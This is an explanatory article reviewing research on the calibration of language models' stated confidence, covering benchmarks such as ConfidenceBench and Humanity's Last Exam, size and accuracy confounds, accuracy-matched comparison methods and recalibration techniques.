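In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, compared the stated confidence of 15 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their test, ConfidenceBench, has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it.
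- Calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.
- "Unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

The models are prompted to give a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means complete certainty and 25 means a random guess among the four options. The main measure is the Brier score. Random guesses with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 model versions did worse.

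With internet access and a minute per question, one human volunteer got a Brier score of 0.105 and an accuracy of 70.5%. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had better Brier scores, and the volunteer's ECE of 0.053 was the lowest. But a single volunteer's results can't show how people in general would do.

The table pairs larger and smaller models by release. Each score is an average over three runs.

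| Larger / smaller model | Brier | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6 | 0.103 / 0.145 | 76.0% / 69.0% | 0.069 / 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 / Sonnet 4.5 | 0.149 / 0.183 | 74.5% / 70.8% | 0.141 / 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 / Sonnet 4 | 0.191 / 0.251 | 67.3% / 57.8% | 0.124 / 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 0.103 / 0.367 | 82.7% / 55.3% | 0.086 / 0.344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro / Flash | 0.213 / 0.227 | 69.4% / 60.6% | 0.198 / 0.188 |
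| GPT-5 Standard / Nano | 0.117 / 0.133 | 76.6% / 70.5% | 0.067 / 0.083 |

The larger model had the better Brier score in every pair, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that scale improves calibration. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and the larger model was also more accurate in every pair. By ECE, Claude Opus 4.5 was worse calibrated than Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly worse than Flash. These two larger models had better Brier scores because they answered more questions correctly or were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

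The model sizes are also guesses, because none of the three companies publishes parameter counts for these models. "Larger" here means a more expensive product tier. Tiers can differ in training as well as size, and Opus 4.1 came out later than Sonnet 4.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst score, 0.367, even though it is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, which scored 0.213 and 0.227. Its low accuracy explains only part of this. If it had given every answer a confidence of 55.3%, equal to its accuracy, it would have scored about 0.247. Instead, nearly all its stated confidences were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions. A company's newest model can therefore be much worse calibrated than its older ones if it belongs to a cheaper tier.

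#### Reasoning effort

GPT-5 has a setting for how much it reasons before answering, which allows a comparison with size held constant.

| Version | Brier | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |

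Going from low to standard effort improved the Brier score by 0.024, more than the 0.016 difference between Nano and the full model at standard effort. Both smaller models also scored better than the full model at low effort, despite being less accurate. A comparison of sizes that ignores the effort setting could therefore rank the models incorrectly.

These gaps are small, though. The low-effort score had a standard deviation of 0.016 across the three runs. All three runs used the same 200 questions, so that standard deviation doesn't measure how much the scores would change with different questions.

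Refusals also affect the comparison. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, and most refusals across the models came on word-lookup questions, often because of copyright. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. This improves a model's score if it would otherwise have given a confident wrong answer, but worsens it if the model would have answered correctly.

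### Small open models: higher accuracy, the same confidence

Open models allow a cleaner test because their sizes are public. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, August 2026) tested 11 tuned models from three families. The models answered 1,271 school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, giving an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 for each.

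In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right answer came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

| Model | Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
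| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 26.4% | 0.546 | 24.8% | 0.539 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 63.5% | 0.240 | 41.6% | 0.425 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 75.8% | 0.164 | 50.7% | 0.401 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 25.5% | 0.687 | 23.7% | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 72.6% | 0.224 | 41.2% | 0.541 |
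| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 89.2% | 0.068 | 67.1% | 0.262 |

ECE fell in 15 of the 16 steps from one size to the next. The exception was Qwen2.5 on ARC, where it rose slightly between 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters.

This is one of the most consistent size trends in the comparisons, but the larger models did not state lower confidence. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a nearly fixed level of confidence.

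For example, suppose three models of increasing size always state a confidence of 0.9, and their accuracies are 30%, 60% and 90%. Their ECEs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so the largest model looks perfectly calibrated and the smallest looks badly calibrated, although all three state the same confidence.

Gemma's results on ARC come close to this. Assuming the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidences were 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, while their accuracies rose from 25.5% to 89.2%. Discrimination hardly changed, with AUROCs of 0.516, 0.544 and 0.509. By the same calculation, Qwen2.5's average confidence rose by about 10 points between the two sizes and its accuracy by only 8.5, which may be why it broke the pattern. Its discrimination did improve somewhat, with AUROC on ARC rising from 0.522 in the smallest model to 0.655 in the largest.

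#### Removing the general overconfidence

A fitted temperature could not correct the smallest models. Temperature can move a confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it, so if a model's stated confidence is always above 0.5 and its accuracy is below 0.5, its ECE stays above 0.5 minus its accuracy. For the smallest Qwen2.5 on TruthfulQA, this limit is 0.276, and the best temperature left an ECE of 0.283.

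Shen therefore also used Platt scaling, which adds a shift:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $p$ is the stated confidence, $p'$ is the corrected one, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to 200 separate questions. A negative $b$ can lower a stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.3. With this correction, the size trend largely disappeared. On ARC, ECE was 0.022 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.033 for the largest, and 0.030 for the smallest Gemma model and 0.051 for the largest.

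Most of the trend therefore came from the gap between each model's usual confidence and its accuracy. Platt scaling with a positive $a$ didn't make the small models' confidence informative, because it keeps the answers in the same order and leaves AUROC unchanged.

### Hard tests and easy tests

If stated confidence stays high whatever the accuracy, models should be overconfident on hard tests and less so on easy ones. People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. In May 2026, Michael and colleagues reported this effect in 11 language models, including reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and chat models such as GPT-4o. Across the question sets, the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test but mostly underconfident on easier reading and science questions.

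Logic puzzles and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty within a single kind of question. A typical question gives the sex of an American who has lived to at least 25 and asks the model to guess that person's age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers can compare this with the actual probability, which they get from official life tables.

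As the allowed error grew, the models' average stated confidence rose less than the actual probability that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, they stated 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. But some of them may have been recalling the life tables. An automated check found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard–easy effect remained when the researchers left out every answer with signs of recall.

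#### Why a fixed test can favour large models

The same test can be hard for a small model and easy for a large one. On an easier test, the three models that always state 0.9 might have accuracies of 90%, 95% and 100%. Their ECEs would then be 0, 0.05 and 0.10, so the largest model would look the worst calibrated. Researchers usually choose tests that still challenge the best models, which puts small models at a disadvantage.

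Michael and colleagues' results include a clear case of such a reversal. On the logic puzzles, OpenAI's o3 was 96.5% accurate and had an ECE of 0.15, far better than the 0.57 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On the reading questions, o3 was again more accurate (97.7% to Llama's 83.8%), but its average stated confidence was only 75.6%. Its ECE was 0.22, worse than Llama's 0.12.

They tested only one family with two known sizes, Llama 3.1. The table shows its results on all six question sets.

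| Questions | Accuracy, 8 billion | Accuracy, 70 billion | Confidence, 8 billion | Confidence, 70 billion | ECE, 8 billion | ECE, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 33.7% | 38.4% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| True or false | 69.3% | 78.6% | 86.0% | 90.6% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Reading | 83.8% | 91.9% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Science | 91.1% | 95.4% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
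| Judging given answers | 52.1% | 52.1% | 71.2% | 63.7% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| LifeEval | 48.4% | 53.5% | 59.9% | 72.0% | 0.14 | 0.19 |

On the first four sets, the larger model was more accurate and had a lower ECE, but it was never less confident, which is the same pattern Shen found.

The last two sets are more informative because accuracy had little or no room to rise. In one, both models judged the same given answers, about half of which were deliberately false, so "accuracy" is the share that were true. The larger model was better calibrated here because its confidence was lower. On LifeEval, even perfect guesses would average only 56.8%. The larger model guessed slightly better than the smaller one, but its confidence was 12 points higher and its ECE was worse. Its confidence did respond a little more to difficulty.

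These two results conflict, and the LifeEval result is fragile. When Michael and colleagues left out answers that showed signs of recall, the larger model had the lower ECE, 0.093 against 0.116. But that comparison isn't fair either, because the remaining questions differed between the models and were easier for the larger one. A formal correction for accuracy would need more models than these.

### Humanity's Last Exam

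*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 very hard questions written by nearly 1,000 experts in mathematics, science and the humanities. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported calibration errors of 73–89% for the first eight models, none of which answered more than 13.4% of the questions correctly.

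These are root mean square (RMS) errors, which square the gaps, as one of Anthropic's scores did:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

With the same bins, the RMS error is at least as large as the ECE. Scale AI published the most recent figures for named models on 18 February 2026, and the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces them. The table compares some of these figures with the early results.

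| Model | Results from | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2025 | 4.6% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 24.4% | 67% |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 45.9% | 50% |

Rising accuracy could explain most of the improvement. Between the two Gemini models, accuracy rose by 41 points and calibration error fell by 38, so there is no sign that the newer model was less confident. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 Pro, accuracy rose by 29 points and the error fell by 40, which suggests that stated confidence fell too.

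Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well their stated confidence reflects that a test is too hard for them. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025, two models had accuracies of 21.6% and 20.3% but calibration errors of 72% and 34%. The second must have stated much lower confidence, since its average can't have been above about 54%. Most of the companies don't publish model sizes, so the leaderboard can't show whether size contributes to such differences.

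How the organisers chose questions also raises the calibration error. They tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. On a test made up of only the 100 questions it got wrong, its accuracy would be zero and its calibration error 90%. The effect should be smaller for models that weren't used to select the questions, which may account for some of the improvement since 2025.

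Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) presents a corrected version of the test. On the full set, the corrections raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 40.4% to 48.2% and lowered its calibration error from 56% to 49%. On the revised questions alone, its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. In September 2026, Scale Labs announced another updated version, HLE-Rolling, on its *Humanity's Last Exam* page. HLE-Rolling also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so its calibration errors will not be directly comparable with those from earlier versions.

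Phan and colleagues treat high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that either can occur without the other. A model that always gives a false answer and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. If its answers were all correct and it still stated 0% confidence, the error would be 100%.

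## Comparing small and large models at equal accuracy

As Shen's small models showed, ECE can fall a long way without any change in confidence, just because a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of $q$, and its accuracy $a$ is below $q$. All its answers fall into one bin, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = q - a$$

If two models always give a confidence of 0.9 and are right 60% and 80% of the time, their ECEs are 0.3 and 0.1.

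The Brier score has the same problem:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = q^2 - a(2q-1)$$

The two models score 0.33 and 0.17. Whenever the constant confidence is above one half, greater accuracy improves the score.

The problem doesn't go away when confidence varies. Let $\mu_1$ be a model's average confidence in its right answers and $\mu_0$ its average confidence in its wrong ones. If the model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy:

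$$\mathrm{ECE} = \bigl[\mu_0 + (\mu_1-\mu_0)\,a\bigr] - a = \mu_0 - (1+\mu_0-\mu_1)\,a$$

Suppose two models use only the confidences 0.8 and 1. Both use 1 for 60% of their right answers and 10% of their wrong ones, and 0.8 for the rest, so their mean confidence is 0.92 on right answers ($\mu_1$) and 0.82 on wrong ones ($\mu_0$). If one model is 60% accurate and the other is 80% accurate, their ECEs are 0.28 and 0.10.

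Someone who takes a confidence of 0.9 at face value is better off with the more accurate model, and ECE correctly reflects that. But ECE can't show whether larger models are better at judging their own answers or only better at answering.

### Matching accuracy in three ways

In June 2026, a framework called ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation) offered three ways to compare two models as if they were equally accurate.

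The simplest way to compare two models at equal accuracy is to keep only the questions that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, both models get 400 right and 250 wrong, only the larger model gets another 250 right, and only the smaller gets the last 100 right. The larger model's accuracy is 65% and the smaller one's is 50%, but on the 650 questions with shared outcomes, both have an accuracy of 61.5%. ACE computes ECE and Brier scores only on questions with shared outcomes.

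Another method keeps every question but reweights one model's answers. To bring a model with accuracy $a$ to a target accuracy $t$, each answer gets the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} t/a & \text{if it is right} \\ (1-t)/(1-a) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If a model is right 80% of the time and the target is 60%, each right answer counts as 0.75 answers and each wrong one as 2. Out of 100 answers, the 80 right ones then count as 60 and the 20 wrong ones as 40. For the models that always give 0.9, this weighting raises the more accurate one's ECE from 0.1 to 0.3, which removes the difference between them. It also makes the estimate less precise, because a few wrong answers carry much of the weight. In this example, the 100 answers are only as informative as 80 equally weighted ones.

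In the remaining method, both models give their confidence in the same pool of candidate answers, so the share of right answers is the same for both without any weighting. But the test no longer measures each model's confidence in its own answers, and the ACE researchers treat it as a diagnostic rather than a replacement for the usual tests.

### What happened to the size trend

The ACE researchers compared the 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the 20- and 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models. They used five datasets:

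- FreshQA: 600 open factual questions.
- TriviaQA: 1,500 open factual questions.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions.
- LiveBench: 200 reasoning problems.
- MMLU-Pro: 2,841 harder MMLU-style questions in computer science, chemistry and physics.

The three measures of confidence were a stated number from 0 to 100, P(True), and the share of ten sampled answers that matched the first.

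Before any adjustment, differences in ECE were negatively correlated with differences in accuracy (correlation −0.67, 95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). Only 15 of the 40 comparisons are between model sizes, and the other 25 are between two reasoning levels of the same model. The correlation also doesn't prove that accuracy caused the differences in ECE, since a more accurate model could also be a better judge of its answers. Anthropic found no correlation across BIG-bench tasks, but this doesn't contradict the result here because Anthropic's comparison was between tasks rather than models.

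Matching accuracy reversed the ranking of the small and large models in 0% to 53% of cases, depending on the confidence measure, the score and the matching method. When the researchers included comparisons of reasoning levels, reversals were much less common if the models' accuracies were within ten percentage points of each other before matching. Many reversals were also uncertain. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the questions at random, 122 of the 265 reversals in the full study persisted in at least 95% of the samples.

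The table shows ECE with stated confidence on the three largest datasets. Each cell gives the smaller model's figure and then the larger one's.

| Test and family | Accuracy | Unadjusted | Shared outcomes | Reweighted | Shared candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, Qwen2.5 | 21.4%, 38.7% | 0.533, 0.423 | 0.546, 0.561 | 0.568, 0.584 | 0.459, 0.387 |
| FreshQA, Llama 3.1 | 32.1%, 49.3% | 0.507, 0.329 | 0.466, 0.505 | 0.472, 0.519 | 0.442, 0.316 |
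| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 | 41.4%, 71.7% | 0.328, 0.206 | 0.270, 0.276 | 0.328, 0.400 | 0.284, 0.186 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 | 59.9%, 79.1% | 0.299, 0.189 | 0.183, 0.183 | 0.299, 0.295 | 0.236, 0.188 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 | 49.0%, 71.6% | 0.448, 0.230 | 0.283, 0.280 | 0.448, 0.436 | 0.342, 0.311 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 | 31.6%, 57.6% | 0.573, 0.285 | 0.494, 0.341 | 0.577, 0.402 | 0.475, 0.285 |

Without adjustment, the larger model had a much lower ECE in every comparison. Matching by shared outcomes or by weights removed or reversed this advantage on the factual questions, and removed most of the larger Qwen's advantage on MMLU-Pro. But the larger Llama was still clearly better calibrated on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and LiveBench after matching, so accuracy does not explain its whole advantage.

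When the models judged the same candidate answers, the larger one had the lower ECE in all six rows of the table and in all four Qwen and Llama comparisons on the two smaller datasets. This is better evidence of an effect of size than the unadjusted scores, because higher accuracy can't explain the lower ECE. The result didn't hold for every measure of confidence. With P(True), the larger Qwen was better calibrated on all five datasets, but the larger Llama was better calibrated on only two. With agreement between samples, the larger model was worse calibrated in all six comparisons in the table.

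P(True) also gave the most one-sided result after reweighting. With P(True), the larger Qwen or Llama model had the lower ECE in seven of ten comparisons before reweighting and in one of ten afterwards.

The GPT-OSS results are missing from the table because the published figures appear to contain an error. In the comparison by size, each GPT-OSS model has the same matched scores as in the comparison with its own low-effort setting, where the target accuracy was different. So the published scores do not compare the two sizes at equal accuracy. Some sampling scores on GPQA and LiveBench are also identical before and after reweighting for both models in a pair, which is implausible when their accuracies differ. These problems may also affect the reversal rates, which makes them less reliable than the pattern in the larger datasets.

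The researchers also compared the two Qwen2.5 models on two tasks with partial credit, using 500 examples of each task. One task was to follow several instructions at once, and the other was to write programs that passed a set of tests. The larger model's ECE was lower by 0.058 on the instructions and 0.080 on the programs. After reweighting, it was higher by 0.031 on the instructions and 0.085 on the programs.

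### Reweighting can penalise a calibrated model

Reweighting can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident, as this calculation (not from the ACE researchers) shows. Suppose a large model is right 90% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.9, so its ECE is zero. Reweighting its answers to bring its accuracy down to 60% gives each right answer a weight of about 0.67 and each wrong one a weight of 4. Its confidence is still 0.9, so its ECE becomes 0.3.

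A small model that is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.8 is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.2, while the large model has an ECE of 0. After reweighting, the large model's ECE rises to 0.3 and the small model's stays at 0.2, so the small model looks better calibrated. This happens only because the large model's confidence matches its real accuracy instead of the artificial accuracy created by reweighting.

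Calibrated models that vary their confidence have the same problem. If a share $p$ of the answers in a bin is right, reweighting changes it to $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t/(1-t)}{a/(1-a)}$$

Reweighting from 90% to 60% accuracy divides the odds of a correct answer by six in every bin. Answers with a calibrated confidence of 0.5 are then right 14% of the time, and those with 0.99 are right 94%. Only confidences of exactly 0 or 1 are unaffected. A calibrated model can therefore keep a low ECE after reweighting only if almost all its confidences are close to 0 or 1, which requires excellent discrimination between right and wrong answers.

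This effect could be large in the ACE results. On FreshQA, reweighting the larger Llama's answers to lower its accuracy from 49.3% to 32.1% roughly halves the odds that an answer is right. If the model had been perfectly calibrated beforehand, its answers with a confidence of 0.80 would have been right 66% of the time after reweighting, a gap of 0.14. Its actual disadvantage after reweighting, with stated confidence, was only 0.047. A small reversal is therefore weak evidence that the smaller model was better, though the calculation doesn't show that the larger Llama was better, because it was far from calibrated on FreshQA.

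The choice of target accuracy also matters. If the small model is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.6, reweighting the questions to raise its accuracy to 90% makes it underconfident, with an ECE of 0.3. In most published comparisons, the smaller model's scores hardly change, so reweighting mainly penalizes the larger model for being calibrated.

Keeping only the questions with shared outcomes can also distort calibration. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose the larger model always gives a confidence of 0.65 and the smaller one 0.5, which makes both perfectly calibrated. On the 650 questions that remain, the larger model's ECE is 0.035 and the smaller model's is 0.115.

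#### What forecasters already knew

Published discussion of ACE does not seem to have raised this objection yet, but forecasting researchers have known about the underlying problem for years. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) compared a forecast that used all the available information with one that added 2.5 to each prediction. The good forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the distorted one 6.96. When they scored only the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the distorted forecast looked better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12.

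They also explain why weighting by outcome is risky. The Brier score is proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. With the weights from the calculation above, a model whose answer has a 90% chance of being right would get its best expected Brier score by reporting

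$$\frac{0.67 \times 0.9}{0.67 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.6$$

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) makes a similar point about supermarket sales. Every item that sold no units on a given day had a forecast above zero, so even a perfect set of forecasts looks too high for those items. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast, as ECE does, instead of by outcome. This matters for another of the ACE results, where high confidence on questions that both models got wrong counts as a sign of overconfidence. A calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.9 will get about 100 of them wrong, and its confidence in all 100 will be 0.9.

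The ACE researchers justify their weights by analogy with medical and social research, where investigators reweight groups that differ in some background characteristic. But a characteristic such as age is normally fixed before the treatment begins, whereas whether an answer is right depends on the model being tested. A calibrated model's confidence should, in turn, depend on how often it is right.

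Reweighting estimates how well calibrated a model would be on harder questions if its confidence in right answers and in wrong answers stayed the same. This may be a good approximation for the small models that state nearly the same confidence whatever their accuracy. A better model might become less confident on harder questions, which reweighting can't detect. Researchers could test for this directly by giving the larger model questions hard enough to lower its accuracy, provided they don't choose the questions by looking at its mistakes.

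### Discrimination and recalibration

Other methods don't change the mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose three models always give a confidence of 0.9 and are right 60%, 80% and 90% of the time. The table shows how different methods would score them. Recalibration here means correcting each model's confidence using separate labelled questions.

| Method | Question it answers | 60% right | 80% right | 90% right |
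|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted ECE | Can a user take the confidence at face value on this test? | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| ECE reweighted to 60% | What if the model were right less often but expressed confidence in the same way? | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| AUROC | Does confidence separate right answers from wrong ones? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ECE after recalibration | How much error remains after a simple correction? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

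Only the unadjusted ECE distinguishes the three models. Using it is reasonable for checking whether answers given 0.9 confidence are correct 90% of the time, but misleading for finding out which model best judges individual answers.

A more refined calibration score doesn't remove the problem. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) proposes a score for ranking models. It compares predicted and actual outcomes at each level of confidence and is less sensitive to how often a model uses each level. But in this example, the models still differ in their share of right answers at a confidence of 0.9, so their scores would differ too.

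#### Measures of discrimination

A model's AUROC doesn't change if it is right more often but the distributions of its confidence on right answers and on wrong answers stay the same. In the earlier example with confidences of 0.8 and 1, AUROC is 0.75 at both accuracies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that results for discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, vary by task and by how researchers obtain the model's confidence.

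Some researchers also want to correct for how good a model is at the task. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) recommends the M-ratio, which divides how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers by how well the model performs the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) found that recent models, including GPT-5, fell short of the ideal M-ratio on every task, though GPT-5 did better than the other models on one of them.

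The M-ratio needs tasks with two possible responses. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) argues that it does not work for open-ended questions, and instead measures the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that is removed by knowing the model's confidence. A score of 0 means that confidence gives no information about correctness, and 1 means that it fully determines whether the answer is right. Cacioli tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 TriviaQA questions. The least accurate, the Llama 3 base model, answered 47.8% correctly, with a score of 0.300 and an AUROC of 0.847. The most accurate, the tuned Gemma 2, answered 62.7% correctly, with a score of 0.151 and an AUROC of 0.760.

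The models are too similar in size to test the effect of scale, but they show that a more accurate model doesn't always have more informative confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) likewise found that discrimination varied widely between language models and was not perfectly related to accuracy. But discrimination and accuracy were closely related in the 14 chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested, so the strength of the relationship depends on which models are compared.

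Marking errors can also distort these comparisons. Cacioli first reported that this measure ranked the four models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. But the marking program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it failed to recognise right answers inside longer sentences. Correcting the marking weakened the inverse relationship on TriviaQA and removed it on Natural Questions. ACE's matching methods are vulnerable to the same kind of error because they depend on knowing which answers are right.

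#### Correcting each model first

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, recommend recalibrating models before comparing them. They studied models that turn questions into database queries. On the SPIDER test, a 3-billion-parameter T5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were both right about 74% of the time. The T5, which had extra training for this task, had an ECE of 0.163, and the Llama had 0.416. After Platt scaling, the two-number correction that largely removed the size trend in Shen's small models, the ECEs were 0.062 and 0.044. The large difference had come from a general error in the level of confidence, and correcting it left the Llama with the lower ECE.

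They compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 on a harder test, BIRD, fitting the correction to 1,000 separate examples.

| Measure | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 36% | about 53% |
| ECE before correction | 0.172 | 0.234 |
| ECE after correction | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| Brier score after correction | 0.213 | 0.232 |
| Brier score of a constant equal to accuracy | 0.230 | 0.249 |
| AUROC | 0.691 | 0.665 |

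The larger model was more accurate but had the higher ECE before correction. After correction, the two models had equal ECE. The smaller model still had the better Brier score, but Liu and colleagues warn against reading this as better calibration, because the smaller model would also score better if each model always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

Recalibrating models before comparing them removes some of the differences in calibration that the comparison is meant to measure. Users without labelled examples have to rely on a model's original confidence, and a correction fitted to one kind of question may not work on another. A corrected model can also have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) replaced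 every confidence of an image classifier with its accuracy on separate images. Its ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, compared with 0.026 after temperature scaling, and its accuracy did not change. But its Brier score rose from 0.227 to 0.275, because the new confidence was the same for every image. They recommend always reporting a proper score alongside ECE.

One way to compare models with different accuracies is to measure how much their corrected confidence improves such a score over a constant confidence. On BIRD, the Brier score improved by 0.0171 for the smaller Llama and 0.0173 for the larger one. By this measure, the two models' confidence was about equally informative, although the larger model answered far more questions correctly.
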